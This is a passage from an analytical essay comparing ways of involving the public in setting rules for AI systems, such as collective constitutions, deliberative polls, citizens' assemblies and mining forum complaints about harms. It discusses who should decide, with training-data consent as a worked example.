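Later rounds have moved beyond the behaviour of chatbots. The organisation developed one, about AI agents, with the Industry-Wide Forum that Stanford and six companies held in 2025. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that nearly half of the respondents wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and that most thought the builders should bear the main responsibility. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the eighth round, in which 1,041 people in 64 countries considered how to share the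 wealth that AI creates, a question that no model's constitution could settle.

The dialogues' influence is hard to judge. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test assumptions and plan evaluations, but it does not name a rule that a developer changed as a result. It also lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft Research as partners and Google's charitable arm as a funder. A reader commenting on the project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* objected that users already distrust the organisations the project works with.

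Another of the organisation's methods depends less on developers' cooperation. It brought together about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives to define political bias in AI. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, with over 70% consensus across the political groups. An outsider can run such a test on any publicly available model and publish the score without the developer's consent, though the developer can ignore the result.

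### Who should decide

In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) argues that a constitution written by a company lacks legitimacy, however good its principles are, because the company is making political choices for people who never authorised it to. Publishing the document helps, because people can criticise it, but they have no right to change it. Abiri proposes that the public draft a constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. The law would then require or strongly encourage developers to use it for every leading model in the jurisdiction.

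By this standard, both companies' experiments were consultations. The companies chose the questions, researchers chose the cut-off or the prompts, and no participant could block a decision. The instructions for the 2023 experiment included a promise to give people "a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Anthropic has acknowledged only one lasting effect on Claude, the addition of a single principle.

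OpenAI gives several reasons for keeping the final decision for itself. Participants ranked answers to individual prompts, without necessarily considering what would happen if a model gave similar answers to millions of people. They did not weigh allowing erotica against children's safety or the risk of emotional reliance. They also could not know what else the company was about to change, or whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends.

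The point about scale is convincing for tailored political content. A participant could sensibly approve of a single letter written to appeal to farmers, which is ordinary campaigning, but millions of messages, each adapted to one voter's fears, could distort an election. Participants' rankings of four answers don't show what they think about tailoring at that scale.

But OpenAI could still include the public in the decision by asking a better question. It could describe the risk to participants in a deliberative poll and ask whether they would accept it. OpenAI's knowledge of what a model can do gives it a good claim to decide what is feasible, but doesn't make it better placed to decide how much political persuasion a society should tolerate. OpenAI also has its own interests. One of the three goals in the Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate", which the public may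 care about less than the company does.

OpenAI also argues that it limits its own power by imposing few fixed rules. Users can change most of the defaults, including a model's tone and point of view, so the company doesn't have to settle every moral disagreement. This works well for matters that affect only the user, but it doesn't help the subject of a deepfake or the target of a scam, because they can't change the settings of someone else's chatbot.

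Under Abiri's proposal, a government that organised the drafting could influence what every model in the country is allowed to say, and governments already disagree about whether misinformation or emotional dependence counts as a harm. Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment and assumes that constitutional training works as its developers claim, but the adherence scores of 79% and 84% suggest that it works only partly.

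Even a constitution written entirely by the public would leave many decisions to whoever applies it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares language models to judges, who have to interpret general rules in cases their writers did not foresee. In training, the developer selects the prompts and decides what counts as a good interpretation. A public principle such as "be fair and impartial" could therefore produce quite different models at two companies. Citizens would need some say over the test cases as well as the constitution's text.

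A developer could share some of this power without giving up every safety decision. Before asking the public, it could announce which rules are open to change, how much support a change needs, and on what grounds it may refuse one. Participants could then vote on the final wording. Under such terms, OpenAI could still have refused to allow tailored political content, but it would have had to justify the refusal by a standard set before it saw the public's answers.

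## How the methods compare and how they can be joined

A public vote on a constitution's wording would still cover only how a model behaves. People on a forum can complain about anything an AI company does, but the company doesn't have to respond. The other methods have different strengths and gaps:

| | Mined list | Deliberative poll | Citizens' assembly | Collective constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
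| Finding unexpected harms | Good, if people notice the harm | Poor, because organisers write the options | Fair, because members can add harms | Fair for model behaviour, poor for company conduct |
| Speed and cost | Days or weeks; about $3,500 in computing | Recruitment, two surveys and a weekend event | Months; up to millions of dollars | Quick to collect, but needs a training run |
| Who is represented | People who post | Roughly the public, minus those who decline | A small group matched on chosen traits | A matched sample, minus people who don't follow AI |
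| How informed the views are | First-hand experience, no briefing | Briefing and discussion | Several days of evidence and debate | No briefing or discussion |
| Where capture enters | Posts, definitions and names | Questions and briefing | Topic, witnesses and staff | Seed statements, moderation and cut-off |
| Effect on a model | Indirect; staff must write a rule | Indirect; the sponsor decides | Weakest; advice usually goes to governments | Most direct, if a developer trains on it |

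Mining is as quick as the table suggests only if someone runs it continuously. Rowe and colleagues argue that it can cut the time to detect a harm from months to days. Posts about the loss of GPT-4o surged within days in August 2025, but Rowe and colleagues analysed them with a version of Gemini from August 2026. The $3,500 cost also excludes the researchers' time.

The estimate of an assembly's cost comes from *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023), which proposed a cheaper alternative. An assembly's weak influence on models matters less when the remedy is a law or a change in how a company behaves.

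### Training on people's data without consent

Many people object when companies train AI on their data without asking. The Reddit taxonomy has 8,091 posts about this, 1.4% of the total. One person discovered that a platform's posts and comments had been going to an AI company for two years. Another found that an email feature required access to all their messages for training, and that the provider had switched it on by default. A third keeps a dated record of privacy settings because app updates keep reversing them. When a fourth tried to opt out, the platform demanded screenshots showing that its models held their personal information.

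These accounts don't fit the subcategory's definition well. Gemini defined it as developers scraping artwork, personal writing and biometric data from the web. Only one of the five accounts that Rowe and colleagues print is clearly about scraping, and it comes from someone who wanted to protect documents such as a CV. The other four are about settings and terms in services that people already used. A company that read the definition but not the posts might stop scraping and leave its default settings unchanged.

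The count also omits everyone who hasn't discovered that a company uses their data, as well as those who know and don't mind.

A deliberative poll could ask people whether training on personal data should be allowed by default with a right to opt out, only after a person agrees, or not at all. It would show how many people prefer each option before and after they hear the arguments. In Meta's 2023 forum, opinion on the use of past conversations shifted away from secret use and towards use with notice and a right to delete, and opinion on training might shift in a similar way. The poll would miss settings that revert after an update unless the organisers already knew about them.

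A citizens' assembly could recommend a law that requires consent and an inspector to enforce it. The Swiss assembly had already objected to the unauthorised use of authors' work and the misuse of personal data. But such a recommendation would not show how many people outside the assembly agree, and 40 members are unlikely to include anyone who has tested whether an opt-out works.

A collective constitution would probably produce a principle such as "The AI should respect users' privacy". But by the time a model has learned to follow it, the company has already trained on users' data. The moderators of the 2023 experiment might have removed a statement against training on private messages as irrelevant. A narrower principle could work, such as "The AI should tell people accurately whether the company may train on their conversation, and admit when it doesn't know".

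### From a category to a rule, a test or a training example

To apply that narrower principle, a developer has to turn it into something more precise. Each step involves a value judgement:

| Step | Example | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A user asks whether the company will train on the chat, and the chatbot wrongly answers no | Whose cases to collect |
| Concept | Questions about what happens to a user's data | Whether to include data about the user's friends or customers |
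| Rule | If a user asks, give the current policy and the place to change the setting | Whether to inform only those who ask |
| Test | 200 such questions, with a pass mark | How many wrong answers to tolerate |
| Training example | Two answers, with the better one marked | Who decides which is better |

The first three steps come from *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024). A case is one model input and its output, and a concept is a named and defined group of cases. A rule specifies whether to block the output, add a warning, or rewrite the output to remove or include a certain concept when a concept appears.

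Twelve AI safety specialists at Apple tried the approach on an imaginary feature that summarises emails and text messages. They wrote 24 rules and defined 31 concepts, 28 of which were unique to one person. Even when two people chose the same concept, they defined it differently. One described bullying as hateful content meant to make someone feel bad, and another as content that affects the user's mental health. A thoughtless joke that hurts someone is bullying only by the second definition. If professionals at one company differ this much, anyone who writes a rule from a heading on a mined list still has to decide much of what the heading means.

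A heading such as "violent content" also isn't enough to decide what the model should do. One specialist wanted summaries to keep violent threats and add a warning, because a person in danger needs to know about them, but someone working only from the heading might block them.

The right action also depends on how well a classifier recognises the concept. Lam and colleagues tested a language model on ten of the specialists' concepts. Its recall was 99% on the sample they checked, but its precision was 67%, so about a third of the flagged cases didn't belong. That error rate may be acceptable for a warning, but if the rule blocked those cases, users would lose a good deal of harmless material and have a new reason to complain about censorship.

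*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lets the people affected by a rule help word it. Participants vote on whether specific cases should be allowed, whatever the current rule says. They also label whether the rule would allow each case, and the software alerts them when the label and the majority vote conflict. This separates a badly worded rule from a real disagreement. For example, people may all support "no training without consent" but disagree about whether a box the company has already ticked counts as consent.

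In a three-day trial, 68 students in two university courses wrote rules on using generative AI for coursework. In each course, one group worked with cases and another used a version of the software without them. A rule counted as well supported if votes for it exceeded votes against it by more than half the size of the group. In one course, 74% of the rules written with cases met this standard, compared with 23% of those written without them. In the other course, the figures were 73% and 37%.

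The groups with cases also had AI assistants, so the benefit may not have come from the cases alone. Outside students who rated the rules saw no significant difference in quality, and some found the case-based ones too detailed. The method seems better at helping a group agree on its rules than at producing rules that outsiders rate more highly.

Once a rule exists, engineers can use it for both testing and training. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company uses its rule book as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. It also tests its models on a set of difficult prompts, and in early 2025 it planned to add cases from real use. A mined list of harms could supply such cases. Rowe and colleagues suggest that testers concentrate on the harms growing fastest in public discussion. Speed of growth is a convenient guide, but it favours harms from new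 products over harms that have been common for years.

Training examples don't guarantee that a model will follow a rule. Lam and colleagues used up to five examples to teach a small model to leave unwanted material, such as graphic violence, out of its summaries. The share of summaries containing it fell from 72% to 31%. A developer therefore has to test the model again after training and decide whether the remaining failures are acceptable.

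### A joined procedure

The methods can be joined so that each one does the part it is best at:

1. **Mining proposes harms.** Analysts build a list from forums, news and complaints. They run the process several times, because one run can miss whole categories. When Lam and colleagues hid 8 of 18 known categories from their tool, it recovered 40% of them on average in one run and 72.5% over three.
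2. **Investigators check them.** An engineer can opt out of training on a test account, install an update and see whether the choice survives. A regulator can ask the company whether it used the data of people who had opted out.
3. **A random sample deliberates.** Participants receive the verified facts, decide which harms matter most, and consider what they would give up to prevent them. They can also name harms that the list lacks.
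4. **A named body decides and gives reasons.** The body could be a company's board, a regulator or a parliamentary committee, as long as it has the power to act. It answers each recommendation in public.

If investigators confirm a harm such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, the developer should fix it at once, without waiting for the third step. Deliberation is more useful where the remedy has drawbacks that reasonable people might weigh differently.

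A list of AI's harms doesn't include the harms of going without it, so the organisers have to ask about them. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows one way to do this. Its 295 participants, all in the United States, each chose a use of AI and described the harms and benefits of developing it, then those of not developing it. The harm they expected from not developing it was the factor most strongly linked to their judgement of whether it should be developed.

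The participants had chosen the uses themselves, and 83% were in favour, so the link might be weaker for practices that people dislike. The question is still worth asking about training data, because a model trained only on the data of people who opt in might work less well for groups who seldom do. A participant who has read only complaints would be unlikely to think of this.

The last step leaves the decision with a body that people can hold responsible. Revel and Pénigaud argue that software for summarising collective opinion should work like a compass, helping people find a direction without prescribing a route. They regard using it to make binding decisions as a dangerous misuse, because the public has no single will for a procedure to measure, and the design of the procedure influences the result. Abiri, by contrast, wants the law to back a publicly written constitution. Letting the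 body refuse a recommendation but requiring it to give reasons is a compromise between these positions.

### The 2023 experiment and related trials

Konya and colleagues tested much of the procedure in 2023, as part of an OpenAI programme on democratic input to AI. They wrote three sets of rules for AI assistants, on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each took about two weeks and followed five steps:

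1. Between 250 and 300 Americans learned about the subject in an online dialogue on a platform called Remesh. They wrote answers to open questions and voted on one another's answers.
2. Software ranked the answers by agreement across demographic groups. GPT-4 turned the best ones into draft clauses, and the organisers chose which to keep.
3. Experts, including doctors and United Nations staff, suggested corrections.
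4. Another 250 to 300 people criticised the revised draft, and the organisers revised it again.
5. A further 1,000 people voted on the final version.

Between 75% and 81% of the final voters supported each set of rules, including at least 70% in every demographic group the researchers examined. The vaccine rules had at least 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. Recruiting participants cost $9,500 to $12,000 per set of rules. At those prices, mining a forum and then running such a process would cost about $13,000 to $15,500, plus the cost of the staff, investigators and experts.

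The high support is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody voted on a competing set of rules. Rules written by doctors alone might have received just as much support. Few people would oppose medical rules such as telling users that the AI is not a qualified professional (81% support) or directing them to emergency services when a life is at risk (79%). In the final dialogues, support for the rules also rose after people had rated each clause separately.

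Ranking answers by agreement also doesn't work for subjects on which no consensus exists but someone has to decide, as Konya and colleagues acknowledge. Training consent may be one of these. They grouped people by demographic traits such as age or party, so people harmed by a particular practice would not have counted as a group whose agreement mattered.

The experiment began with topics the organisers had chosen, so it lacked the mining step. It also lacked a body with a duty to respond. In another experiment with OpenAI, the public had more say over the topic. According to a transcript from PDIS, a digital innovation team in Taiwan's government, 1,000 Americans ranked competing values, such as honesty and harmlessness, and helped set the agenda for an online deliberative forum.

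OpenAI's August 2025 exercise came closer to the last step, because the company gave reasons when it turned down or deferred proposals that many participants supported. But participants had not deliberated with one another, and OpenAI didn't ask them to vote on the result. An obvious next trial would combine the final vote of 2023 with the published reasons of 2025.

### Steering at the handovers

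The main objection to a joined procedure is that every handover between methods gives the organisers another chance to steer it. They decide which of the mined harms the investigators check, which findings go into the briefing, which recommendations become draft rules, and which drafts reach the body that decides. Each choice may look reasonable even if together they produce the result the sponsor wanted.

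Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their organisers chose what participants learned, the questions they answered, the clauses in the first draft and the later edits, and found the experts through their own contacts. Konya works for Remesh, the company whose platform the experiment used. Course instructors similarly took over the students' rules on generative AI and merged them into official policies, but they showed students the result and asked for comments.

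A final public vote offers limited protection against a company removing clauses the public supports. Suppose a dialogue on training data produces ten clauses with about 80% support each, and the company's staff drop only the one that requires users to opt in. The remaining nine could still win 80% in the final vote, because voters never see the missing clause.

Publishing the results of every step would expose this kind of steering. A journalist could compare the ten clauses with the nine and ask the company why one is missing. Outsiders could also check whether the briefing left out a harm that investigators had confirmed. Konya and colleagues published their code and data, so other researchers can repeat the ranking with different groups and see which clauses change.

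Publishing the record can't reveal an option that nobody proposed. If the briefing describes every choice about training data as a setting that users can switch off, participants may never think of requiring consent first, and the record won't show a deleted consent clause. Critics who read the briefing afterwards could object, but participants would already have formed their views. To prevent this, organisers would have to publish the briefing before the discussion and let critics add to it.

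Publication doesn't force anyone to act either. A company can publish every vote, reject the most popular proposal and face few consequences if few people read the documents. A regulator that can demand a reply has more influence over the company than a public archive does.

A different organisation could also run each step, so that no single sponsor controls them all. The most sensitive handover is from the published recommendations to the draft rules. Two teams could each draft rules from the same recommendations without seeing each other's work, and the public sample could choose between the drafts where they differ.
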